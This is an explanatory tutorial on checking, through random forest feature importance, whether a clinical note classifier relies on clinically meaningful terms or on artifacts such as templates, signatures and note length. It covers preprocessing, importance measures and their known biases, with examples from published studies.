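# Using random forest feature importance to check whether a clinical text classifier relies on clinically meaningful terms

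## The check and the ideas it rests on

A clinical text classifier is a program that labels notes written by doctors or nurses, for example as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Researchers use them to find patients for studies and to estimate who is at risk of a disease. They train a classifier on notes whose labels they already know, then measure its accuracy on held-out notes, which were not used in training.

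A high score on held-out notes doesn't show which words the classifier relied on. Suppose one ward ends every note with the same template sentence, and most of its patients have pneumonia. A pneumonia classifier can score well using that sentence alone. Its score stays high on held-out notes from the same hospital because they contain the sentence too, but its accuracy falls at a hospital whose notes don't. The sentence is an artifact term, meaning one that predicts the label through the author, site, template or data processing rather than through the patient's condition.

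Even within one hospital, a classifier's performance can fail to carry over to later patients. In *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*, Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026) trained classifiers to predict six kinds of management decision from the referral notes, age, sex and referring department of 447 young patients whom a Turkish university hospital saw between 2013 and 2019. They then applied the classifiers, unchanged, to 209 patients from 2022 to 2025. In the later period, the AUROC for psychosocial decisions was 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Performance held up much better for medication decisions. The mix of referring departments and the frequency of several decisions had changed between the periods, so artifact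 terms may not be the cause. But the hospital could not have predicted the later performance from accuracy on the earlier notes alone.

The check looks inside the classifier instead. It has five steps:

1. Prepare: the analyst turns the notes into a table of terms and takes out text that gives the label away.
2. Train: the analyst fits a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to the table and measures its accuracy.
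3. Rank: software computes an importance score for every term and sorts the terms by it.
4. Judge: clinicians go through the top terms and decide which ones they would accept as evidence about the condition.
5. Test: the analyst deletes or adds the suspicious terms and measures how far the predictions move.

### From notes to a table of terms

A random forest needs numbers, so the analyst first picks the terms to count. A term can be a word, a word stem, a short phrase or a code for a medical concept. Each note becomes a row and each term a column. Take three invented notes: "Cough and fever. Infiltrate on film." / "Cough. No fever." / "Cough, fever. Infiltrate left, infiltrate right." Counting three words gives this table:

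| Note | cough | fever | infiltrate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | pneumonia |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no pneumonia |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | pneumonia |

The second patient has no fever, but the table's "fever" column holds a 1 because the count ignores the "no" before the word. Adding a separate column for the phrase "no fever" would fix this case, but it would make the table larger.

Raw counts favor words that turn up everywhere. Analysts therefore often replace them with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a weight that rises with a term's count in the note and falls with its document frequency, the share of notes that contain the term. *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles*, a study of psychiatric notes, gives the usual formula:

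TF-IDF = (count of the term in the note) × log(number of notes / number of notes that contain the term)

"Infiltrate" occurs twice in the third note and appears in two of the three notes, so its weight there is 2 × log(3/2), or about 0.81 with natural logarithms. "Cough" appears in every note, so its weight is log(1), or zero, and its column doesn't help tell the notes apart. Real tables have far more columns. *Toward a Clinically Actionable, Electronic Health Record–Based Machine Learning Model*, a study of blood sugar control in young people with diabetes, used 250 single words and 250 two-word phrases. Güneysu and Benk Ayaz allowed up to 12,000 terms.

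### How a tree splits on a term

A decision tree sorts notes with a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one term, such as whether the value for "infiltrate" in a note is above 0.4. All training notes start in one group. The algorithm tries the available terms and thresholds, picks the question that best separates the labels, divides the group in two, and repeats the search within each part. It stops dividing a group when all its notes have the same label or when it reaches the analyst's size limit. To classify a new note, the tree applies the questions until the note reaches a final group, then assigns the most common label among the training notes in that group.

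The usual measure of how well a split separates the labels is based on Gini impurity. As Louppe explains in *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), this is the chance of mislabeling a randomly chosen note from a group if you draw its label at random in the group's own proportions. If there are two labels and a share p of the notes has one of them, the impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all the notes have the same label and 0.5 when the labels are evenly mixed. The value of a split is the group's impurity before the split minus the average impurity of the two resulting parts, weighted by size.

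Louppe gives an example with ten cases and three yes-or-no variables, which we can treat as ten notes and three terms. Eight of the notes are about patients with the condition, so the impurity before any split is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

| Term | Condition among notes with the term | Condition among notes without it | Impurity after the split | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.240 | 0.080 |
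| B | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 0.267 | 0.053 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 0.317 | 0.003 |

The tree splits on A. Error counts would not have favored this split, because "condition" is the majority label on both sides of all three splits, so each one misclassifies the same two notes. Gini impurity also accounts for one side becoming purer, which makes the next split easier. Here, splitting the five notes without A on B separates them completely, since the three with the condition all contain B and the other two do not. The tree does not use term C.

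The algorithm is greedy, meaning it chooses the best split available at each step and never revises it. Practical methods use this greedy approach because finding the smallest tree that fits the data is computationally intractable in general.

TF-IDF weighting also has less effect on trees than its popularity suggests. A tree splits a column at a threshold, so only the order of the column's values matters. The inverse-document-frequency factor multiplies the whole column by one number, which leaves the possible splits the same unless that number is zero. The weighting does change a tree when the software also rescales each note's vector to a common length, because a term's value then depends on the other words in the note.

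### What a forest adds

A single tree is unstable because a slightly different set of notes can change its first question and everything below it. A random forest reduces this instability by growing hundreds of different trees and combining their predictions, by majority vote or by averaging probabilities. The trees must differ because combining identical copies would gain nothing. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) related a forest's error to the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them.

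The trees differ because the algorithm makes two kinds of random choice. It trains each tree on its own random sample of the notes, drawn with replacement, so some notes appear several times and others not at all. At each split, it also considers only a random subset of the terms. A common subset size, and Louppe's default in his experiments, is the square root of the number of terms, which gives 100 candidates per split in a table of 10,000 terms. Without this restriction, nearly every tree would split first on the same very strong term. The restriction sometimes leaves the strongest term out of the candidates, so the algorithm can split on a slightly weaker one instead.

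Sampling with replacement leaves some notes out of each tree's sample. If the algorithm draws 1,000 times from 1,000 notes, the probability that any given note is never drawn is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. The notes left out of a tree's sample are the out-of-bag notes for that tree. In a forest of 500 trees, each note is out-of-bag for roughly 184, and the votes of those trees give a prediction for a note they were not trained on. Analysts can therefore estimate accuracy without setting any notes aside. This estimate has the same weakness as one from ordinary held-out notes, because out-of-bag notes come from the same hospital and contain the same templates as the training notes.

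### The two importance measures and their origin

A forest of 500 trees is too large to read, so importance scores are the standard summary. Impurity importance (also called Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity) is the total reduction in class mixing from a term's splits, averaged over the trees. Permutation importance is the drop in predictive score after shuffling a term's values among the notes. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, presents both measures. It also warns that importance does not measure how well a model will do on new patients, which bears directly on the template sentence.

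Both measures grew out of work by the statistician Leo Breiman. His 1984 book with Friedman, Olshen and Stone, *Classification and Regression Trees*, defined an importance score for single trees. At each split, the score gave every other variable credit for how closely it could reproduce the chosen split. According to Louppe, this was meant to be fair to variables that were narrowly passed over. The forest, which Cutler's timeline of Breiman's work in *Random Forests for Regression and Classification* dates to 2001, made this credit less necessary because the random subsets already give those variables a chance to be chosen. Louppe attributes both forest measures to Breiman's publications of 2001 and 2002. In 2014, Louppe also remarked that little was known about how they work, despite their wide use.

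Researchers were still training random forests on clinical word counts in 2026. In *Early prediction of Alzheimer's disease using longitudinal electronic health records*, Li, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used the notes of 61,537 US veterans with an Alzheimer's diagnosis and 234,105 matched veterans without one. The features were TF-IDF weights for 122 keywords that six experts had chosen. The AUROC was 0.861 with notes up to the day before diagnosis and 0.577 with notes that stopped ten years earlier. Memory, attention, hearing, pain and activities of daily living were among the top terms. To check performance at new hospitals, the researchers also trained and tuned the forest on 117 of 130 medical centers and tested it on the other 13. The day-before AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.862. All 130 centers belong to one health system, so this is good evidence about performance at another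 veterans' hospital but weaker evidence about hospitals outside that system.

Random forests do not always perform best in such comparisons. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating natural language processing-derived features from pathology reports into machine learning models*, tested five algorithms for predicting thyroid cancer recurrence in 310 patients. Adding TF-IDF terms from pathology reports to the structured records raised the forest's cross-validated AUROC from 0.450 to 0.683. XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, achieved the highest AUROC, 0.744. It used groups of related words instead of single terms. Only 23 patients in the training set had a recurrence, so the ranking of the algorithms could easily change with more data.

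### Three questions that one list seems to answer

A ranked list of terms invites several readings at once, and it supports them to very different degrees.

The list most directly shows which terms one forest uses, given one table of features. *Treatment burden and health-related quality of life in adults with multiple conditions*, which ranks patient characteristics instead of words, describes its scores as "conditional on the selected predictor set". This condition matters a great deal for notes. Li and colleagues let only expert-chosen keywords into their table, so no template phrase could have reached the top of their ranking. That is a sensible way to build a predictor, but because experts had already chosen the terms, the fact that the top ones look clinical is not independent evidence that the forest works for clinical reasons.

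Comparing how often a term occurs under each label shows whether it is associated with the label in the notes, and this requires no classifier. The result can differ from the forest's ranking. If "dyspnea" and "breathlessness" always occur together, both have the same association with heart failure, but a given tree needs only one of them. A forest's ranking can also differ from the results of a regression. In the survey data used in *Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana*, a woman's knowledge score ranked second by impurity importance. A logistic regression, which estimates each variable's separate contribution, found no significant effect for it (p = 0.642). The researchers suspect that knowledge matters in a non-linear way or in combination with other variables, but they did not test this. They also warn against taking the importances as evidence of a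 causal pathway.

A clinically meaningful term is one that a clinician would accept as evidence about the condition. Deciding whether a term qualifies takes medical knowledge and some knowledge of how people write notes, so the forest and the notes are not enough. In the thyroid study, the strongest predictor was a group of words about removing lymph nodes from the neck. Lee and colleagues caution that these words may stand for the operation itself and the more extensive disease behind it, so they may not be an independent sign of risk. In the Alzheimer's study, the keyword counts treat "good mood" and "mood dysphoric" alike, as one mention of "mood". If "mood" ranks high, then how often clinicians write about a patient's mood helps the forest predict, but the counts don't record what they wrote about it.

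### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a classifier is plausible if it looks right to an expert, and faithful if it describes what the classifier actually does. An explanation can be one without the other. A random forest that detects pneumonia might rank "infiltrate", "cough" and "sputum" highest but still get much of its accuracy from two hundred template phrases with small individual scores. The top of that list is plausible but misleading about how the forest works. In another forest, one radiologist's signature line might rank first, which a clinician would call absurd even though it could accurately describe what the forest relies on.

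Readers can also infer more from a plausible word list than the scores support. *Ordinal sentiment classification in cancer support forums* describes several classifiers trained to grade the emotional tone of posts by patients and caregivers. "Lose", "die" and "feel" ranked near the top in a random forest and in two other models. Family words such as "mom" and "husband" were also important, and the paper suggests that they help to put the emotional language in context. That may be right, but an importance score is a single number per word and doesn't show what role the word plays. "Mom" might instead mark posts by caregivers, who may write in a different tone from patients.

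Clinicians who judge a list of terms are measuring its plausibility. To test its faithfulness, an analyst has to remove a term from the notes, rerun the classifier and see whether the prediction changes. An analyst who instead keeps adjusting the table until the top terms look medical may get a more presentable list from a forest that still depends on the template.

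## Preparing the notes and training the forest

A term can appear in the ranking only if it has a column in the table, and the analyst chooses the columns before training. Some of these choices look like routine cleaning but remove terms that the check is meant to catch.

### One row per note or per patient

Each row should represent the unit that the label describes. If the label describes a patient, the analyst can join all of that patient's notes into one row. Turner, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Word2Vec inversion and traditional text classifiers for phenotyping lupus*, did this for 662 patients of a rheumatology clinic, 322 of whom had lupus, an autoimmune disease. However, raw word counts then rise with the number of visits, so almost any common word can help identify patients who visit often.

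If the label describes a note, each note gets its own row. Humbert-Droz, Mukherjee and Gevaert (2022), in *Strategies to Address the Lack of Labeled Data for Supervised Machine Learning*, trained classifiers to detect symptoms such as cough in 545,468 outpatient notes from 93,277 patients. Rows from the same patient often repeat each other, partly because clinicians copy old text into new notes. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 23,630 hospital notes in which clinicians had written only 18% of the text themselves, copied 46%, and taken the other 36% from templates. If a clinician copies an unusual phrase through ten notes, the forest treats it as ten separate examples.

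### Which terms get a column

A stemmer cuts off word endings, so that "removing", "removed" and "removal" all become "remov". This combines their counts in one column, but clinicians then have to judge fragments of words. *Comparative Analysis of Text Classification Approaches in Electronic Health Records* (2020) reports tests of several classifiers, none of them a random forest, on whether a note affirms a disease or merely mentions it. Stemming words and removing punctuation changed the best classifier's F1 score from 94.5% to 94.1%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged notes that are truly positive, and recall, the share of positive notes that the classifier flags.) With so little difference in performance, the analyst can choose whatever makes the ranking easiest to read.

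Two-word phrases preserve some word order but enlarge the table. Bollig, Clarke and colleagues (2020) found in *Machine learning for syndromic surveillance using veterinary necropsy reports* that these phrases did not significantly improve the detection of disease in animal autopsy reports. They can still help the check, since "chest pain" is easier to judge than "chest".

Analysts usually set a minimum document frequency, which drops terms that occur in very few notes. The diabetes study described earlier, *Toward a Clinically Actionable, Electronic Health Record–Based Machine Learning Model*, required a term to appear in at least five documents. Such a threshold removes typing errors, but also the names of rare diseases and the signatures of doctors who wrote only a few notes. One rare signature hardly matters, though a hundred together might. Counting patients is safer than counting notes,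 because a phrase copied through five notes of one patient would pass a threshold of five notes.

Some clinical facts depend on a single character. The New York Heart Association (NYHA) classes divide heart failure into four grades, and the patterns in *Discovering and identifying New York heart association classification from electronic health records* cover both digits and Roman numerals. Stripping numbers from the notes removes the digits. By default, the tokenizer in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, splits text into words and discards those with only one character, as Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018) point out in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*. "NYHA III" therefore keeps its grade, while "NYHA 3" and "NYHA I" both become "nyha".

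Turner and colleagues kept digits, and "C3", a blood protein that doctors measure in lupus, came first in their ranking. In an earlier run, identification numbers of lupus researchers had also ranked high. Removing digits would have eliminated both the useful term and the evidence that the classifier was relying on researchers' identification numbers. Punctuation can matter too. Wang, Zipursky and colleagues (2023), in *A computable case definition for patients with SARS-CoV2 testing*, converted symbols into words, so "COVID+" became "covidpunctplus". This term was among the ten strongest signs of a positive case in their classifier, a support vector machine. Without the symbols, "COVID+" and "COVID-" would have been the same term.

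**Stop words** are common words, such as "the" and "of", that analysts often delete as uninformative. Nothman and colleagues compared 52 English lists, which ranged from 24 to 988 words, and found that most include "not". The scikit-learn list they examined also contained "cry", which could matter in notes about infants or depression. Lists can also conflict with tokenizers. The scikit-learn tokenizer turns "doesn't" into "doesn", which is not on its list, so a contraction can leave a trace of negation after stop words are removed, while "does not" leaves none.

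Removing stop words also changes the phrases, because scikit-learn removes stop words before it forms phrases. "History of stroke" yields the useful term "history stroke", but "pain, no fever" can yield "pain fever", a phrase that isn't in the note. Dickinson (2026), in *Stop Removing Stopwords*, tested three standard lists on two ways of classifying US Supreme Court opinions. F1 was lower with stop-word removal in all twelve comparisons. The comparisons overlap and legal opinions are not clinical notes, but the results give no reason to remove stop words by default.

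### Why cleaning should come after the first ranking

Suppose one research doctor wrote most of the notes on lupus patients, and the analyst deletes names, identification numbers and stop words before training. The forest can still use the doctor's habits, such as a favorite abbreviation, the wording of a sign-off or the order of an examination template. Each habit may receive too little importance to reach the top of the list. If the analyst had kept the doctor's identification number, it would probably have ranked high, and the analyst could have seen that the label was associated with the author.

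The analyst should train a first forest on nearly raw text and read its feature importance ranking before cleaning the notes and training again. If privacy rules forbid names, replacing each author's name with a different code still lets the analyst see whether the forest relies on who wrote the note, which a single placeholder for every name would hide.

Template text needs similar care. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) gives text-matching rules that find standard passages, including "negative for" lines and lines that end with the author's name. Cahoon and colleagues built a tool that deletes template text and repeated copies, and it removed 47.3% of all text in a sample of 1,000 patients. In separate tests with language models and embedding-based classifiers, F1 for predicting outcomes changed by −0.011 to +0.018. These models evidently did not need the deleted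 text, but a classifier may still use template text it does not need. Marking template text is therefore more informative for the check than deleting it. If "fever" from a template and "fever" from the doctor's own sentences have separate columns, the ranking shows which one the forest uses.

### Words or concept codes

The analyst can use software to map words to codes in a medical vocabulary, then count the codes instead of the words. The vocabulary is usually the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which gives each medical concept its own code. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" then share a column, so their importance isn't split across two columns.

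However, the mapping makes mistakes. In the lupus study, the software sometimes read "SLE" (systemic lupus erythematosus) as St. Louis encephalitis. *Beyond opinion classification*, a study of health forum posts, found that codes performed slightly worse than plain words and attributed this to mapping errors. Turner and colleagues found almost no difference between their forests, with a test accuracy of 95.25% for words and 95.00% for codes.

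Words are also better than codes for finding artifact terms, even if the final classifier uses codes. A signature or an identification number is not a medical concept, so it normally gets no code and cannot appear in the ranking, just as template phrases could not in the Alzheimer's study.

### Negation and family history

Counting single words loses negation, as with "no fever" in the earlier table. Humbert-Droz and colleagues kept "no" and "not" when they removed other stop words, but a separate column for "no" does not show which term it negates. Two-word phrases capture "no fever" but split "no chest pain" into "no chest" and "chest pain".

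Software that detects negation can help, and researchers use its output in different ways. The pipeline that Turner and colleagues describe subtracts one from a concept's count for each negated mention. The method in *The augmented value of using clinical notes in semi-automated surveillance*, a study of infections after bowel surgery, ignores negated mentions, so "no signs of infection" adds nothing to the count for "infection". *Automatic Prediction of Rheumatoid Arthritis Disease Activity from the Electronic Medical Records* lists some negated codes as features of their own. The choice affects an invented note that reads "Chest pain yesterday. No chest pain today.":

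| Method | Count for "chest pain" | Count for "no chest pain" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore negation | 2 | no column |
| Subtract negated mentions | 0 | no column |
| Drop negated mentions | 1 | no column |
| Give negated mentions their own column | 1 | 1 |

Subtraction makes this note look the same as one that never mentions chest pain. Separate columns work best for this check because the ranking then shows whether the forest relies on the symptom or on its denial.

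The necropsy study shows how lost negation can affect both predictions and rankings. Its forests used single words as features, and 43 of their 53 false positives came from text that named an organ or other biological entity without describing disease there, such as "Kidney: No significant lesions found." In the forest for urinary disease, "lesions" ranked third by impurity importance and "significant" seventh. The forest may have used these two words to recognize reports that found nothing wrong, although a reader would naturally take "lesions" as a sign of disease. Bollig and colleagues did not test this explanation.

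Family history causes a similar error, because "mother had lupus" adds one to the patient's count for "lupus". Turner and colleagues suggest dividing notes into sections so that a classifier can treat family history separately. To create training labels, Humbert-Droz and colleagues checked the ten words on either side of a symptom for negations, past events and relatives. An analyst could use the same rule to create columns such as "family: lupus".

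### Why compressing the table defeats the check

A table with thousands of columns can be compressed before training. In *Prevalence and Nature of Financial Considerations Documented in Narrative Clinical Records*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2018) used 2,000 intensive-care notes that discussed money to train forests to detect whether cost had affected medication, treatment or discharge. They computed TF-IDF weights for stemmed words and two-word phrases, then applied principal component analysis, which replaces the original columns with fewer new ones, each a weighted sum of all the terms. The AUROC exceeded 0.89 for every category.

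However, the forest's importance scores apply to the new columns. One of them might be 0.6 × "insurance" + 0.5 × "afford" − 0.3 × "ventilator", plus thousands of smaller parts. If that column ranks first, the analyst cannot tell from its score which of those words helped. Looking up the weights does not solve this, because principal component analysis does not use the labels, and a large weight shows only that a term varies together with others across the notes. Importance scores for the dimensions of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, have the same problem. Compression was not a problem for Gordon and colleagues because they needed predictions, not a word list. An analyst who plans to read the ranking should shrink the table by dropping whole columns, so that the remaining ones keep their names.

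### How TF-IDF can carry note length

Rescaled TF-IDF creates a less obvious problem. By default, scikit-learn divides each note's weights by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that every note's vector has length 1. An example in scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* has six documents and three terms. The first term occurs in all six documents, and exactly three times in each of these four:

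| Count of first term | Counts of the other two terms | Final value of first term |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0 and 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2 and 0 | 0.47 |

The same count gives a word a smaller value in a longer note with more different words. If all weights were equal, a word that occurs once would have the value 1/√20, or 0.22, in a note of 20 different words and 1/√200, or 0.07, in a note of 200. A tree that splits on "patient" at 0.1 would then separate long notes from short ones. The formula given earlier would set a word found in every note to zero, but scikit-learn adds 1 to the logarithm, so trees can still split on these words. Bollig and colleagues instead divided each count by the number of words in the report, which also makes a word's value depend on length.

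Note length can predict the label, since sicker patients may have longer notes. It can also indicate the year a note was written. Cahoon and colleagues cite a study of nearly three million outpatient notes whose median length grew by 60.1% between 2009 and 2018. Raw term counts partly reflect length because common words occur more often in long notes. Recording only whether a term is present reduces this effect. The analyst can also add note length as a separate column. If that column ranks high, the analyst can see that the forest relies on length, which might otherwise appear only as an unexplained score for "patient".

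### Splitting the notes

The held-out notes should differ from the training notes in whatever way the analyst is worried about. The minimum is to split by patient, as Humbert-Droz and colleagues did, with 60% of patients for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. Gordon and colleagues split their notes at random, which could put notes from the same patient, containing the same copied sentences, on both sides of the split. Out-of-bag estimates have the same problem if the forest samples notes rather than patients.

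The diabetes study randomly divided its data into three parts and tested on each in turn. The parts contained 1,291, 1,288 and 1,381 young people, a total of 3,960, but the study had only 1,743, so many of them must have been in both the training and the test data. Postal code was among the ten most important features. The researchers connect it to social and economic differences, which is plausible, but it could also have helped the forest match test records to people in the training data. Splitting the data by patient would help distinguish these explanations.

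Splitting the notes by author, site or year exposes other artifacts. If accuracy is high on a random split but falls when each doctor's notes are all in either the training set or the test set, the forest was probably using individual doctors' habits. Humbert-Droz and colleagues tested a TF-IDF logistic regression classifier on discharge summaries from another institution. Recall and AUROC were 20 to 30 points lower than on their own hospital's notes. The type of note and the source of the labels also differed, so the new site may not account for the whole drop.

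The analyst should use only the training notes to build the vocabulary, compute document frequencies, and make any selection of terms that uses the labels. Turner and colleagues kept the 100 highest-ranking terms and repeated the selection within each training portion.

### Settings that affect the ranking

Four settings of the forest matter most for the importance scores:

- **Number of trees.** With few trees, the ranking can change noticeably when the analyst trains again with a different random seed. Humbert-Droz and colleagues used 100 trees, Turner and colleagues 300, and Bollig and colleagues 1,000.
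- **Depth.** The diabetes forest had 40 trees with at most seven levels of questions. Such a tree has at most 127 splits, so the whole forest had at most 5,080. With 17,466 features to choose from, more than 12,000 of them must have had an importance of exactly zero, whether or not they were related to the outcome.
- **Leaf size.** A leaf is a final group in a tree. If leaves can hold a single note, trees keep splitting on terms that separate a handful of notes, perhaps by chance. The diabetes study required at least eight rows per leaf.
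- **Terms tried per split.** A larger number leaves less importance for near-synonyms of the strongest terms. Bollig and colleagues' final forest for gastrointestinal disease tried 10% of the terms at each split, or about 259. The square-root rule would have given about 50.

Analysts usually tune a random forest's settings for accuracy. Two equally accurate forests can still rank terms differently, so a published ranking should include the settings used to produce it.

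### Checking performance before reading the ranking

Software computes importance scores even for a forest that predicts poorly. In the symptom study, the forests trained on the smallest data set predicted few or no positive notes, while logistic regression worked on the same notes. Logistic regression also outperformed the forests at every larger size. The notes evidently contained useful information that the forests did not capture well. A likely reason is that only 2% to 10% of notes were positive for a given symptom, so most leaves had a negative majority. Giving positive notes more weight in training or lowering the threshold for a positive prediction might have helped.

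Accuracy alone would have hidden this failure, because at those rates a classifier that labels every note negative is right 90% to 98% of the time. The analyst should look at recall, F1 and AUROC, and compare the forest with a logistic regression and with a rule that gives every note the same label.

Bollig and colleagues' main forests pass this test. Two veterinary pathologists labeled 1,000 reports and agreed on 97.2% of the labels. Using 2,594 single words, mostly from the diagnosis sections of the reports, the forests reached F1 scores of 0.923 for gastrointestinal disease, 0.960 for respiratory disease and 0.888 for urinary disease. Logistic regression scored only 0.642 on the urinary task. Words such as "enteritis", "pneumonia" and "kidney" ranked highest, and the forests' scores are high enough that it is reasonable to ask what those words contribute.

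The same researchers also trained forests on the first section of the reports, which describes what the pathologist saw with the naked eye. For urinary disease, F1 fell to 0.042, whereas labeling every report positive would have scored 0.245. A ranking from that forest would not be worth showing to a clinician, even if its top words looked sensible.

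## Computing impurity importance and correcting its biases

Once a forest predicts well enough, the analyst can rank its terms. People usually look at impurity importance first because it takes almost no extra computing. The algorithm already calculates how much each split reduces impurity while it grows the trees, so the software only has to add up those reductions for each term.

### The formula

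Suppose a split divides a group of n notes into a left part and a right part. Its impurity decrease is:

decrease = (n / N) × [G − (n_L / n) × G_L − (n_R / n) × G_R]

N is the number of notes in the tree's training sample, n_L and n_R are the sizes of the two parts, and G, G_L and G_R are the Gini impurities of the whole group and of the parts. The expression in square brackets is the same reduction as in the earlier example with terms A, B and C. The factor n / N is the share of notes that reach the split, so a split that divides ten notes near the bottom of a tree usually counts for much less than one that divides a thousand at the top.

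A term's importance in one tree is the sum of the impurity decreases at every split on that term. Its importance in the forest is the average over all trees, and a tree that never splits on the term counts as zero. If "dyspnea" (shortness of breath) scores 0.12 in one tree, 0.06 in a second and 0 in a third, its importance in that three-tree forest is 0.06.

The *RandomForestClassifier* in scikit-learn rescales these raw scores so that they sum to 1 over all terms. This leaves their order unchanged but makes the size of each score depend on the number of terms. A score of 0.02 is twice the average when there are 100 terms and 200 times the average when there are 10,000.

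The rescaled scores also sum to 1 in a forest that has learned nothing, so some feature ranks first even when none is informative. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that if every feature is noise and a tree keeps splitting until its leaves are pure, the noise features' scores add up to all of the impurity the tree started with.

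### Why a common sign outscores a more specific one

In an invented set of 100 notes, 50 are about patients with heart failure, so the impurity is 0.5. "Dyspnea" appears in 32 of the heart failure notes and 8 of the others. "Orthopnea" (breathlessness when lying flat), a more specific sign of heart failure, appears in only 5 notes, all about patients with heart failure.

| Term | Positive among notes with it | Positive among notes without it | Impurity after the split | Decrease |
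|---|---|---|---|---|
| dyspnea | 32 of 40 | 18 of 60 | 0.380 | 0.120 |
| orthopnea | 5 of 5 | 45 of 95 | 0.474 | 0.026 |

For "dyspnea", the 40 notes with the word have an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the 60 without it have 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Their weighted average is 0.4 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.42 = 0.38, which is 0.12 below the starting value. The five notes with "orthopnea" have an impurity of zero, but the other 95 are still almost evenly mixed, so "orthopnea" scores about a fifth as much as "dyspnea" despite being more specific.

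The reason is easier to see if the formula is rearranged. When a column records only whether a term is present, a first split on it has the decrease

decrease = 2 × f × (1 − f) × d²

where f is the share of notes that contain the term and d is the share of positives among notes with the term minus the share among notes without it. The two words have nearly the same d, 0.50 for "dyspnea" and 0.53 for "orthopnea". But f × (1 − f) is 0.24 for "dyspnea" and 0.0475 for "orthopnea", about five times smaller.

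Further down the tree, the factor n / N lowers the score again. Suppose the tree has split on "dyspnea" and next divides the 60 notes without it, 18 of which are positive. "Edema" (swelling) is in 12 of these notes, 9 of them positive. Splitting on it lowers the group's impurity by 0.101. Since only 60 of the 100 notes reach this point, the score for "edema" is 0.6 × 0.101, or 0.061.

This effect of coverage is real, because "orthopnea" can improve the prediction for only a few patients, and a measure of how much the whole forest relies on each term should reflect that. It also occurs in models without trees. In *Random forest Gini importance favors SNPs with large minor allele frequency*, Boulesteix, Bender and colleagues (2011) studied genetic variants, replacing the trees with logistic regressions and measuring importance by permutation. Common variants still scored higher than rare ones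 with an equally strong effect. The researchers leave open whether to call this a bias, since there is no agreement on what an importance score should measure when variables are informative.

Bias in impurity importance is much easier to see when no variable is informative, because all variables should then get the same score and any consistent difference is a bias. Researchers can create this situation by generating labels at random, and such simulations have revealed three problems with the measure.

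### More split points give more chances to look good

Because the algorithm keeps the best threshold it finds, a variable with many thresholds has more chances to separate the labels by luck, just as a researcher who runs many significance tests is more likely to get a false positive. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with unordered categories. A variable with two categories can divide the cases in only one way, while a variable with four can divide them in seven. If each division had an independent 5% chance of appearing to separate the labels, there would be a 30% chance that at least one of the seven did. Divisions of the same variable overlap, so the true figure is lower than 30%, but it is still above 5%.

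Strobl and colleagues simulated 120 cases with a random label and five uninformative variables, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 runs, the average impurity importance was clearly higher for the continuous variable and for those with many categories.

They then made the two-category variable informative, with a 30% chance of a positive label in one category and 70% in the other. Its average importance rose only slightly, and the measure still failed to pick it out despite the strong association. The sample was small and the competing variables were unusually varied, so such a severe failure may not be typical of word counts.

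The number of split points in a table of terms depends on how the analyst fills the cells:

- A column that records presence or absence has one threshold.
- A column of raw counts from 0 to 3 has three.
- A column of TF-IDF weights rescaled for note length can have a different value in every note that contains the term. A word in 40 notes can then have 40 thresholds, and a word in 5 notes only 5.

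Length-scaled weights therefore favor common words. This bias is worse when the table also contains age or laboratory results, which can have hundreds of distinct values. A chance pattern in age may then outrank a yes-or-no column for a real symptom. Recording only presence or absence gives every term one threshold, which removes the bias among the words but discards the counts.

Another option is to change how the trees choose their splits. Strobl and colleagues recommend conditional inference forests, which first pick a variable with a significance test that accounts for its number of categories, then look for the best threshold. They also found that sampling with replacement exaggerates chance associations because some cases appear several times. When they drew 63.2% of the cases without replacement instead, these forests selected all five uninformative variables about equally often. The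 method is slow on large datasets, so Boulesteix and colleagues left it out of their largest simulation. It also produces a different classifier, so it cannot explain a standard forest that a hospital already uses.

### Common words over rare ones

Giving every column the same number of thresholds does not remove the second bias. Boulesteix and colleagues simulated 200 genetic variants in 500 people. Each person has zero, one or two copies of a variant, and the variants had frequencies of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 or 0.4. At the lowest frequency about 10% of people carry at least one copy, and at the highest 64% do. When no variant had any effect, the median importance was 0.58 for the rarest variants and 1.9 for the most common. (These scores come from the R package randomForest, which doesn't rescale them to sum to 1.)

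In a second simulation, a few variants had a real effect. An odds ratio of 3 means each copy of the variant triples the odds of the disease.

| Frequency | No effect | Odds ratio 1.5 | Odds ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |

The last column mostly reflects coverage. The comparison between the first and last rows should worry an analyst, because a common variant with no effect had a median score of 1.6, slightly above that of a rare variant that triples the odds of disease. This got worse with more data. With 10,000 people, impurity importance ranked every variant of frequency 0.4 above every variant of frequency 0.05, whatever their effects.

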